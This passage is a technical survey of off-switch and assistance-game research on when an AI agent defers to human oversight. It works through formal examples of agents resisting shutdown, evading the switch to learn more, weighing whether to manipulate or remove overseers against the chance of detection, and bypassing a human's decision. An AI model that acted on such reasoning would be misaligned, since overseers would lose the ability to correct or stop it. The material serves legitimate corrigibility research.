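A negative Δ isn't necessarily bad. If the agent's beliefs are correct, it means the human does better, on average, when the agent doesn't defer to her. If μ is also negative, an agent that doesn't defer switches itself off, which may waste a good opportunity but does no harm. The dangerous case is an agent that wrongly expects its action to do good and also has a low opinion of the human's judgement.

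### Errors of any pattern

The noisily rational human is most reliable when the stakes are highest. This assumption is convenient but doubtful, since a serious fault can be hard to notice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* drops both this assumption and that of a normal distribution. It models a human who errs as a rational player who, with some probability, has the opposite utility function and so deliberately picks the worse option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive. It is an odd way to describe a mistake, but it doesn't affect the calculations, because with only two options, choosing wrongly and minimising one's utility lead to the same choice.

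Five statistics then determine the agent's choice: the probability that U is at least zero, the average U when it is and when it is not, and the probability that the human decides rightly in each of these cases. The human produces a payoff other than zero only when she lets the action proceed. She does so rightly when U is at least zero and wrongly when U is negative, so the value of deferring is

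When an agent defers to a human who makes mistakes, its expected payoff is P(U ≥ 0) × P(right | U ≥ 0) × E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) × P(wrong | U < 0) × E[U | U < 0], where U is the utility of the agent's proposed action and shutting the agent down has a utility of zero. The first term covers good actions the human correctly allows, and the second covers harmful actions the human mistakenly allows.

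The printed theorem has the probability of a right decision in the second product, although its own proof has the correct one. Subtracting the value of acting at once gives a simple comparison. Deferring is better than acting if

P(U < 0) × P(right | U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] > P(U ≥ 0) × P(wrong | U ≥ 0) × E[U | U ≥ 0],

that is, if the expected harm she stops exceeds the expected benefit she blocks. Deferring is better than switching off if the expected benefit she allows exceeds the expected harm she allows.

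Suppose a programmer reviews changes that an agent proposes to some software. Nine in ten changes are good and worth 10 each, and the rest contain a subtle fault and are worth −50 each. She approves 99% of the good changes but catches only 20% of the faulty ones. On average, per change, she prevents harm of 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 1 and blocks benefit of 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09. Δ is therefore 0.91, and the agent should defer to her even though she misses four faults in five, because she almost never rejects good work.

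If two changes in ten are faulty, acting at once has an expected payoff of −2, so the agent's best alternative to deferring is to switch off. The changes the reviewer approves now have an expected benefit of 7.92 and an expected harm of 8, so Δ is −0.08 and the agent should withdraw its change without showing it to her. Her approval gives too little information about whether a change is faulty to make a risky proposal worthwhile.

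Her overall error rate alone does not determine Δ. In the original case, she misjudges 8.9% of all changes. A reviewer with the same error rate, whose only mistakes were rejecting good changes, would prevent a harm of 5 and block a benefit of 0.89, which would raise Δ from 0.91 to 4.11.

The five statistics are less general than *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* claims. Multiplying the probability that she allows a harmful action by the average harm is correct only if she is as likely to allow a very harmful action as a slightly harmful one. The calculation for beneficial actions needs the same condition. A noisily rational human doesn't meet it. With μ = 0.4, σ = 1 and β = 1, she allows about 70% of beneficial actions and 35% of harmful ones. From these rates and the average benefit and harm, the formula gives deferring a value of 0.36, so the agent would act alone, which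 is worth 0.4. The correct value of deferring is 0.43, so the agent should defer. The formula is wrong because the harmful actions she allows are mostly mild and the beneficial ones she refuses are mostly minor. For such a human, the formula must use the average benefit and harm of only the actions she would allow.

### Learning from her choices

So far the agent has started with a belief about U. Benavoli and colleagues derive this belief from choices the human has already made. They use a *signalling game*, in which a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. The human's message is a list of comparisons between options. The agent uses these comparisons to estimate her utilities, and then acts, does nothing or defers.

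In their example, the human compares risottos that differ only in the amount of butter. For instance, she prefers 6.5 units to 3.5 and 7 to 5. The agent starts with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over utility curves, and uses Bayes' rule to give more probability to curves that fit her answers. After 30 comparisons, its average curve ranks the recipes as she does but still differs in shape from her true curve. Comparisons without errors show only the order of her preferences, so the agent's estimate of how much she prefers one recipe to another depends partly on its prior.

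To model mistakes, Benavoli and colleagues add random noise to the human's utility for each option whenever she chooses. This noise affects both her comparisons and her decision about the switch. Let D be the true difference in value between the agent's proposal and the status quo, and let s be the standard deviation of the noise. She accepts the proposal with probability Φ(D/(√2 s)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If her comparisons have left the agent with a normal belief about D, with mean m and variance v, their formulas simplify to

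Δ = (v/S) × φ(m/S) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/S), with S = √(v + 2s²),

where φ is the standard normal density. This is again the gain from her judgement minus the loss from random corrections.

If the agent is certain, v is zero and only the loss remains, as in the original game. The agent must therefore be uncertain to defer to a human who errs, but uncertainty isn't always enough. With v = 1 and s = 1, Δ is 0.06 if m is 0.4 but −0.09 if m is 1. The two agents are equally uncertain and could consult the same human, but the one with the higher estimate of its proposal's value acts alone.

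Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each one, they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy comparisons and had the agent estimate the function in four ways. An agent that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. The three methods that kept a measure of uncertainty all led to some deference, and their results differed little. The researchers conclude that designers should not use models that make only point predictions, such as an ordinary neural network. The simulations illustrate the theorem more than they test it, since an agent that treats its best estimate as exact has no uncertainty by construction. But they show that a fairly rough approximation of the uncertainty is enough to restore much of the deference.

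The human generally has no reason to misreport her preferences, because the agent pursues her utility. She does have a reason if she knows in advance that her noisy judgement will favour the status quo over a better proposal. Going by that judgement, she would want to mislead the agent into making the same mistake. Benavoli and colleagues expect honesty to be best over repeated interactions, but leave the proof to future work.

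An agent that consults a fallible human must also decide what to propose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, compare several rules for this. Under the "corporate" rule, the agent proposes the option the human is most likely to accept. They chose the name because the rule leads to many exchanges, and most companies that charge for language models by usage earn more from frequent use. Under the "collaborative" rule, the agent proposes the option with the highest expected payoff after allowing for the human's mistakes. The collaborative rule suits the off-switch game better because it maximises the value of deferring, and it favours good options that the human can recognise as good.

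### Options she cannot rank

Some apparent mistakes come from the way the agent asks. Suppose Alice cares about both comfort and price, and one hotel is 4 better than another on comfort but 3 worse on price. She may consider neither hotel better overall. If she has to choose, she must weigh comfort against price, and her weights may vary from day to day. Suppose the weight on comfort averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the remaining weight goes to price. The comfortable hotel is better by 0.5 on average, but Alice picks the other one about 24% of the time. If a hotel were instead better on both, by 0.6 on comfort and 0.4 on price, its average advantage would also be 0.5, but she would always choose it.

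Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational human who makes forced choices in this way looks noisy to the agent, and noisier the more her values conflict. An agent that is certain of her average utility would then have no incentive to defer to her. They consider this a basic flaw in how developers train language models on human preferences, since annotators usually have to pick the better of two answers and cannot call them incomparable. The flaw is real, but an agent that is sufficiently unsure of the human's utility will still defer to her even if she looks noisy.

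Their remedy is to let her say that she cannot rank the options. The agent then learns a separate utility function for each of her values, and considers one option better than another only if it is better according to every function. Benavoli and colleagues show that, by this standard, neither acting nor switching off is better than deferring to a rational human. This result is weaker than the original theorem, under which deferring was at least as good as the alternatives. The agent may be unable to rank two moves, so the designer must add a rule that makes it defer in that case.

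Their result also covers only cases in which one option is better than the other by every measure. Suppose a new hotel is equally likely to be 10 better on comfort and 1 worse on price, or 10 better on price and 1 worse on comfort. Alice knows which it is and keeps her old hotel unless the new one is better on both counts, so she always refuses. Rob doesn't know which it is, so he expects the new hotel to be 4.5 better on both comfort and price. If he compares these averages, booking without asking is better on both counts, although Alice is rational and has made no mistake.

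## Agents whose beliefs about the human are wrong or settled

An agent that knows how often a human errs can work out when to defer to her. If its beliefs about her are wrong, the same calculation can lead it to ignore her when she is right. An agent also has no reason to ask her anything if it believes it has nothing left to learn from her.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses an example to show how one programming mistake can remove an agent's incentive to defer to the human. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) The agent can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only she knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to her. The agent learns about θ from her orders and assumes she gives a random order less than 1% of the time.

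There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus in the agent's code. The faulty agent then believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both better than the alternative, which is worth 1. The human's orders can change its belief about θ, but it takes the risky action regardless. In the 5% of cases in which the code is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other cases contribute at most 1.45, so the total is negative whatever she orders.

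Carey then adds an off switch that the human can use after the agent has started the risky action but before any harm occurs. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty agent ignores the switch because it expects 2 or 54 from continuing. It has ruled out that the action could be harmful, so it expects deferring to bring only an occasional mistaken shutdown, which makes Δ slightly negative. The human does better if the designers hard-code the agent to stop on command. She can then order the safe action and shut down any agent that disobeys, which brings her 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

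The hard-coded stop fails if the agent can reach the risky action by a route on which the human cannot stop it. A faulty agent takes that route because she might otherwise shut it down. Carey considers two repairs. One gives the agent a large reward for shutting down, but this makes sound agents shut down too, so the human gains nothing from the game. The other gives the agent, on shutdown, whatever reward it expected to gain by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the agent's reward, but not if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for instance because the agent can use the switch's parts for something else.

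A wrong prior can be as harmful as a wrong sign. Suppose the reward function is correct and the agent believes that the human gives each wrong order with a probability of 0.5%. The agent should continue only if the probability that θ is 1 is below 1/26. A shutdown order multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 199, which is enough to make most agents stop. But an agent that initially put the probability that θ is 1 below about 1 in 5,000 continues, although the true probability is 1/2.

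The off-switch theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct, so none of this contradicts it. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when their other precautions have failed, and the agent's prior is one of those precautions. An agent that is corrigible only because it is uncertain must be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system even when the rest is badly wrong. The agent should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a design is feasible within CIRL but does not construct one.

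*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will obey shutdown requests under certain conditions, including that the human never requests a needless shutdown and that the agent knows her values from what it has observed. The second condition is demanding because the agent's reason for deferring was that it did not know her values.

### Obedience over many orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that receives an order from a human in each round and carries out either the ordered action or a different one. An action's value to the human is a weighted sum of its features, such as a hotel's price and comfort, and only she knows the weights. She is noisily rational, so her orders are informative but sometimes wrong.

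An obedient agent repeats all the human's mistakes, so blind obedience is optimal only if she never errs. An agent could instead infer her reward weights from all her orders so far and choose the action that looks best. Milli and colleagues call this agent's expected gain over the obedient one the *autonomy advantage*. The advantage is never negative if the agent's model is correct and the agent acts on the average of its beliefs about the weights.

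The agent must sometimes disobey to gain anything, and it disobeys more as it learns. Suppose Alice orders the best available hotel 70% of the time. The obedience of her agent, Rob, eventually falls to 70% because he overrides her only when she is wrong. An agent gains more in the long run from overriding a human who makes more mistakes, but the gain takes longer to arrive because her orders reveal less about what she wants. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features.

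How the agent estimates the weights affects its early obedience. A *maximum-likelihood* estimate uses the weights that make her past orders most probable and ignores any prior. An agent that uses it (with a very high cap on the size of the weights) follows her first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice, and no other method of inference makes an agent more obedient at that point. Being wrong about her error rate β doesn't change which action this agent chooses, because a wrong β multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A wrong β can change what a Bayesian agent does, because β determines how much her orders count relative to its prior.

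Neither method protects an agent whose model omits something the human cares about. Suppose Alice also wants a quiet hotel, but Rob's model contains only price and comfort. Rob attributes her choices of quiet hotels to random error and starts to overrule those choices once it is confident about her taste in price and comfort. In the simulations, agents with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient agent. Agents with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. These results are a good reason to give an agent too many features rather than too few.

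A model that is too simple can guarantee in advance that the agent will disobey a particular order. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions whose two features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Unless the weights on the two features sum to zero, one of the outer actions is better than the middle one, so the agent never takes it. If the middle action is switching off, the agent will not obey any order to switch off.

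Their proposed check relies on a maximum-likelihood agent with a good model following nearly every first order, as it should. The agent obeys every order during a trial period and works out, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks a feature, and it remains obedient from then on. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this agent did better than an unchecked one when features were missing and just as well when none were.

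Carey objects that the check depends on the agent's own description of what the human did. Suppose the agent cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. The human always chooses the good one, and the agent predicts her choices perfectly and passes the check. It then carries out the bad action in every round. If the good action is shutting down, the agent may never shut down again.

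*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as one over whether such agents' disobedience is a feature or a bug. Disobedience is a feature only if the agent's model is right, and an agent with a wrong model may be just as confident. Milli and colleagues themselves recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

An agent can stop deferring even if nothing is wrong with its model. Suppose it expects an action to be worth 0.4, with a variance of 1, to a noisily rational human whose β is 0.25. It defers as long as the variance is at least 0.2. Suppose also that each choice she makes gives the agent as much information about the action's value as a measurement with a variance of 1, and that its estimate stays at 0.4. The variance falls to 1/2 after one choice, 1/5 after four and 1/6 after five, so the agent stops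 deferring after the fifth choice, even though she is as reliable as before.

This does no harm if the agent has learned the right thing. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* discusses an agent that will learn the wrong thing, a concern associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its example, the agent considers three utility functions equally likely to be the true one. It begins to act on the first, sees its programmers move towards the off switch and concludes that the first was wrong and the other two are equally likely.

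Suppose the agent could achieve 100 under either function if it knew which was correct, but only 50 by compromising between them. If it shuts down, the humans will achieve 60 under the correct function, because they know which one it is. Shutting down is therefore better than compromising, even though the humans are less capable than the agent. But the agent could also evade the switch, study the humans until it knows which function is correct, and then act. If studying them reduces its result by 5, it achieves 95. A capable agent can foresee this, so it has reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

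Designers might try to remove that option by making the agent believe it cannot learn the answer by observing people. Arbital points out that this also removes the reason to defer. The agent expected humans to do well after a shutdown only because it thought their behaviour reflected the true utility function, and if their behaviour does reflect it, the agent can learn the function by observing them.

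The example is consistent with the earlier finding that another source of information can at best match a human who is always right, because this human is not always right by the agent's standard. She chooses 60 when she could have 95. If one of the remaining functions is hers, she is making a mistake and would be better off if the agent ignored her. If neither is hers, she may be right to press the switch, but no evidence will convince the agent. The argument is therefore most worrying when the agent's prior excludes what she wants.

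Stuart Russell's replies in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) focus on the agent's prior. He argues that an agent becomes certain of a terrible objective only if its designers gave every better objective a probability of zero. With a broad prior, the agent will act cautiously, ask permission and continue to observe. Continuing to observe is an action the agent can propose, and unless observing is sure to be harmless, the agent has reason to let the human veto it. Russell adds that if the prior omits the true utility function but includes one that secures 99.9% of its value, people would still probably do far better than they would on their own.

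Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any known learning rule would then leave the agent with an average objective far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an agent that does what people want, but they still could not correct the rule. Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

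Russell's 99.9% does not settle this, because he assumes that the agent's objective leads to nearly the best outcome. Two objectives can match in almost every ordinary situation and still differ on the extreme outcomes that a powerful agent could bring about. But Yudkowsky's expectation about known learning rules is a forecast that the example does not prove. The example does show that uncertainty protects people only while the agent expects to learn from them. After that, their protection depends on what its prior has led it to believe.

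### Override as a pure cost

*The Veto Variable* calls an agent's goal *settled* if the agent believes, from the start or after learning, that human intervention has no corrective value, either as evidence about the goal or as a way of catching the agent's own errors. Let X be what the agent expects to achieve without intervention, v the probability of an override and L the average loss if one occurs. The agent then expects to achieve X − vL. If X is 100, v is 0.1 and L is 50, oversight lowers what it expects to achieve from 100 to 95. Any reduction in v raises that figure, whatever the goal is.

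An agent that is certain of its goal can still welcome oversight if it doubts its own competence. If the agent above expects its overseers to catch errors that would otherwise reduce its payoff by 8, oversight gives it a net gain of 3.

An agent that would gain from a lower v may still do better not to try to lower it. It could comply, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or remove them. Suppose that trying to influence them reduces its payoff by 1 but has an 80% chance of recovering 4 of the 5 it loses to oversight. If the overseers notice, they impose a loss of 60, which is 55 more than the agent would otherwise expect to lose. The expected gain from trying is 2.2 − 55p, where p is the probability that they notice, so the agent should comply if p is above 4%.

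A goal of promoting human welfare rules out eliminating humanity, but it may not rule out manipulating the few people who control the switch. *The Veto Variable* estimates about 20,000 overseers in a world of 8.1 billion people. A goal that simply adds up everyone's welfare would give the harm to those overseers a weight of a few millionths. This result fails if living under unaccountable power harms everyone, or if the goal gives special weight to the people who are worst off.

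The paper acknowledges that its central claim follows almost directly from the definition of a settled goal. It also suggests that such goals are the default in practice, but this is a conjecture, and the paper cites evidence against it. Signs that models guard their goals appear in a minority of leading models and depend more on training than on capability.

The paper also reports a test of whether AI models can find the argument themselves. Eight models from different developers each received the premises in neutral language and were asked, up to ten times, what followed. Six derived the incentive to reduce oversight in most of their answers. In an earlier trial with one answer per model, three had not reached that conclusion because the premises put the override outside the agent's control. The test shows that current models can do this reasoning, but not that any of them has a settled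 goal.

### Two ways to lose the guarantee

Neth grants that the agent is uncertain and wants what the human wants, and gives two reasons why it still might not defer. The first concerns the value of learning:

1. The agent's reason to defer is that it learns about the human's preferences and so makes a better decision.
2. Free information is sure to be worth having only for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
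3. An AI agent may not meet these conditions.
4. It may therefore refuse to learn, and so refuse to defer.

To support the third premise, Neth cites decision theories that people might reasonably want an agent to follow, such as ones that give extra weight to bad outcomes or don't use precise probabilities. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general. Even an agent that usually updates exactly is a physical system that can malfunction, and a sensible agent will assign some probability to that.

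A cautious agent can prefer not to receive free information. Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to Alice, and her answer is right three times in four. By expected utility, booking at once is worth 10 and following her answer is worth 17.5, so Rob should ask. Now suppose Rob uses a risk-averse rule that starts from the worst possible outcome and multiplies each improvement by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Booking at once is then worth −40 + 0.25 × 100 = −15, so without asking, Rob would do nothing, which is worth 0. If he asked and Alice said yes, he would book. But before asking, he values following her answer at −40 + 0.875² × 40 + 0.375² × 60, or about −0.9. He would therefore rather not hear her answer, because a mistaken yes would lead to a bad booking.

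If Alice never erred, asking would have a value of 15 under the same rule, and Rob would ask. The off-switch theorem holds for any decision rule that respects dominance, so Neth's first objection is limited to cases where Alice can err or where the agent hears her answer and then makes its own decision.

Neth's second objection applies even to an agent that maximises expected utility and always updates correctly:

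1. The theorem requires the agent to be certain that the human's answer reflects her actual preferences.
2. A capable agent will give some probability to a misleading answer, since people mishear, lie, deceive themselves and answer strategically.
3. However small that probability is, an agent that is confident enough in its plan does better by acting without asking.
4. Deference is therefore not guaranteed.

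In the earlier example of a hotel worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, Rob gained 0.5 by asking. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, the gain becomes 0.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, Rob would still be willing to listen, since hearing her answer does no harm, but would book whatever she said.

One response is to build an agent that cannot conceive of misleading answers. Neth doubts this is practical, because an agent with such a poor grasp of psychology would do badly at many tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. Another response is that an agent should not defer to an answer that is probably wrong. Neth agrees, if the agent's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying a correct prior over those preferences may be just as hard.

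Neth also argues that failures to defer would matter even if they were rare, because a single one could do permanent harm. For example, an agent might be so confident in a plan to stop climate change that it carries out the plan without asking and permanently turns the sky orange.

An agent will tolerate many more human errors before it acts alone if it thinks a disaster is possible. In the hotel example, Rob is sure that the booking is worth at least −10. Suppose he instead gives a 1% probability to a loss of 1,000 and otherwise keeps the same beliefs. Booking outright is then worth 29.6 and deferring is worth about 40.1 − 50.6ε, so Rob defers unless more than about 21% of answers are misleading.

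Neth concludes that proofs of deference based on strong assumptions may not apply to real agents, while those based on weak assumptions apply widely but prove little. A prior that gives large losses some probability does not guarantee deference, but it makes deference depend much less on whether the human's answers can be trusted.

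## Deference when human and agent know different things

An agent may ignore the human because it has false beliefs about her. It can also have reason to bypass her when all its beliefs are correct and she never makes a mistake, if it knows something about the action that she doesn't. The off-switch game excludes this case by assuming that she knows exactly what the action is worth to her. This assumption is least plausible for the most capable agents, which may have read every file in a project or followed more sensors than a person can watch.

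### The partially observable off-switch game

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, replace the human's knowledge of U with a hidden state that both players may know only partly. The state is drawn at random from a known distribution, and the human and the agent each make a private observation that may reveal something about it. They then make the same moves as in the off-switch game, and their shared payoff depends on the state and whether the action goes ahead.

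The game is an assistance game of the kind studied in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), in which neither the human nor the agent sees everything. It lasts one round, and both players know its rules. The human is rational, and asking her does not itself reduce the payoff. A *policy* assigns a move to each observation a player might make. An *optimal policy pair* is a policy for the human and one for the agent that together have the highest expected payoff of any such pair.

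In the main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

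| Human's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always defers, the human learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, her expected payoff from running the code is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The overall expected payoff is 1.

The agent does better if it runs legacy code at once and defers only when the code is modern. Legacy code is then worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. The human stops modern code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The expected payoff is therefore 7/4, and no other policy pair does as well, so the best agent in this example bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

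When the code is legacy, the human would stop the agent on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. Deferring to her would be worth −0.5 and acting at once is worth 1, so the incentive to defer, Δ, is −1.5. A thunderstorm that cut the power half the time would do less damage, with a Δ of −0.5, because it would stop good and bad actions equally often. Her answer is still rational, because she doesn't know which code the agent has and more is at stake when it is modern. With modern code, her answer is right on both versions and Δ is 2.5.

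### Who should decide

A more general form of the original theorem still holds. A player's observation is *redundant* if it reveals nothing about the state beyond what the other player's observation reveals. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent's observation is redundant, some optimal policy pair has the agent always defer, and if the human's observation is redundant, some optimal policy pair has the agent never defer.

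The proof for the case where the agent's observation is redundant starts with an agent that sees exactly what the human sees. She then knows everything the agent knows, so she can carry out by herself whatever the two could achieve together, and always deferring is optimal. Giving the agent its original observation back can't raise the best achievable payoff, because a redundant observation is at most a noisy version of hers. It doesn't lower the payoff from always deferring either, because an agent that always defers doesn't use what it sees. Always deferring is therefore still optimal.

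The off-switch game assumed that the human knows what the action is worth, but it is enough that she knows everything relevant that the agent knows. This condition is much weaker, but the result for the agent is just as general. In the file-deletion game, a human who could also see the code would get a payoff of 2 from an agent that always deferred, and the same payoff from an agent that could see her version and never deferred. The common payoff counts only what happens to the files, so it gives no reason to prefer that she make the decision.

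### How better information can reduce deference

Most real cases lie between these extremes, and in them an agent does not necessarily defer more as the human learns more. However, Garber and colleagues use a 2010 theorem by Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya to show that giving either player better information never lowers the human's payoff under an optimal policy pair. This is the two-player counterpart of Good's theorem on free information.

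Deference doesn't follow the same rule. In a second file-deletion game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| Human's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of her version. If it is a 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses. If it is a 2, she agrees. The agent's best policy is to defer with both types of code, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

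Now let her see the full version number. She still refuses on version 1.0, but she agrees on version 1.1, where running the code is worth 0.5 on average. The agent now does best to run type A at once and defer only with type B, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. Working out Δ for each type of code shows what has changed:

| What she sees | Code | Deferring | Acting at once | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
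| first digit | A | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| first digit | B | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| full version | A | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| full version | B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

The second digit makes her a much better judge of type B but a worse judge of type A, because on version 1.1 she now allows the code, which is harmful if it is type A. If the agent kept deferring to her on both types, the payoff would still rise from 1 to 7/6. Bypassing her adds the remaining 1/6.

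Keeping the agent ignorant can also backfire. In another example, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. Letting the agent try is worth 2, 3 or 4 respectively to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. An agent that can count the bugs defers when there are few or some and acts at once when there are many, for an expected payoff of 11/6. An agent that cannot tell "some" from "many" defers only when there are few, which lowers the expected payoff to 5/3. It should defer when there are some bugs, where Δ is 0.5, but not when there are many, where Δ is −1. Because it cannot tell the two cases apart, it uses their average, −0.25, and acts without deferring in both.

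### Waiting as a message

In the first file-deletion game, the agent defers only when the code is modern, so a human who knows this policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern. Because deferring conveys information, the agent may communicate best by deferring less often. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies the same inference when asking carries a penalty.

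Garber and colleagues explain the odd effects of information by looking at which sets of states the players can act in. The second file-deletion game has six combinations of version and code, and the players do best by running the code in all of them except the one worth −5. When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, no pair of policies produces exactly that pattern. Seeing the full number makes it possible, but only if the agent runs type A without asking. In other games, a newly possible pattern requires the agent to wait more often, as it did when the agent learned to count the bugs.

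As a remedy, Garber and colleagues add a round in which each player can send the other a message without penalty before anyone moves. If the agent has enough distinct messages to report everything it observes, it can always defer without loss. In the first file-deletion game, one word, "legacy" or "modern", is enough to raise the payoff from 7/4 to the full 2. But if the human can report everything she observes, the agent never needs to defer.

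With too few messages, the results again become irregular. Extra messages never lower the best payoff, because the players can ignore them, but one extra message can turn an agent that always defers into one that rarely does. For example, suppose an agent can face three kinds of case. Without messages, it may do best to refer them all to the human, who has to treat them alike. With two messages, it can label two of the kinds, which makes her answers about those valuable. Using either label for the third kind as well would make that label less informative, so the agent handles the third kind without asking her. If the two labelled kinds are rare, it hardly ever defers. A third message would let it identify all three kinds to her and always defer again.

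Reducing what the human can say may also reduce deference. In one example, an agent that receives a one-bit hint from the human defers in several kinds of case and sometimes acts without consulting her. Without the hint, it defers in only one kind of case and switches itself off in all the others, so it never acts without consulting her. Losing the hint lowers the expected payoff from 1.3 to 1.

### A human who takes the question at face value

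Optimal policy pairs require the human to know the agent's policy and draw the right conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what she could infer from being asked and allows an action whenever her own observation makes it look worthwhile. They consider this more realistic, citing experiments in which people who cannot coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead about each other. In the examples with three versions and with the bugs, she would make the same decisions whether or not she drew the inference.

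More information can make such a human worse off. Suppose she has one of three equally likely versions, and the code is equally likely to be type A, worth 1, 2 and −4 on the three versions, or type B, worth 1, −3 and −4. If she sees her version, she allows the code only on the first, because its average worth on the second is −0.5. The agent always defers, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If she sees only whether she has the third version, she allows the code whenever she has one of the other two. The agent then defers with type A and switches itself off with type B, so the expected payoff is 1/2. A human who took the agent's deferral as a sign that the code was type A would get an expected payoff of 1/2 in both cases.

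An agent that serves the human's interests therefore has a reason to prefer her less informed. This resembles the interference with a human's observations that *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* investigates. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, identifies three factors that can lead an optimal assistant to interfere. Giving the *agent* more information never lowers the payoff with such a human, because her behaviour is a fixed part of the agent's environment.

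If the human ignores what the agent's question reveals, a computer can quickly work out her policy and the agent's best response to it, which is another reason to study this case. Finding an optimal policy pair is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient general method. The proof uses one of these, MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In the proof, the human and the agent each see one randomly chosen point. Acting brings a gain if a link joins their points and a huge loss if the points are the same. The agent can therefore never risk acting alone, and the human must not agree when she sees a point on which the agent would defer. Finding the best pair of policies then amounts to finding the best division of the network into points where the agent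 defers and points where the human agrees.

### Is bypassing her a fault?

By the standard of the game, an agent that runs legacy code without asking is doing its job well, because bypassing the human raises her payoff. Garber and colleagues give two reasons to be concerned anyway. First, it is useful to know when an agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. Second, the payoff is only what the players choose their policies to maximise, and it may leave out some of what the human cares about, since payoff functions cannot express every human preference. Garber and colleagues conclude that designers must weigh payoff against deference for each use of an agent, and they leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

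The second reason seems stronger to me, and the example lets us estimate roughly what would reverse the verdict. The agent gains 1.5 on average each time it bypasses her, so it should always ask if she would give up more than 1.5 to have the final say over what runs on her computer. The agent can be fairly uncertain about the code and still do better by running it at once, as long as the code it takes for legacy is really modern less than 37.5% of the time.

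In this game, though, bypassing her is only a substitute for telling her what the code is. An agent that can write a sentence should report what it has found and let her decide, which is worth more to her than either policy without communication. The problem is harder when the agent knows far more than it can explain or she can absorb. A designer who still wants it to defer cannot rely on the common payoff. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, for example, instead builds deference into the agent's preferences.

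### What an obedient agent needs from the human

An agent's obedience does not make up for what the human doesn't know. In the first file-deletion game, an agent that always defers is worth 2 to a human who knows both her version and the code, 1 to one who knows only her version, and 0.5 to one who knows neither. An agent can also harm her without disobeying any order. If it falsely assures her that its code suits every version, she will let the code run on version 1.0, where she loses 1 on average.

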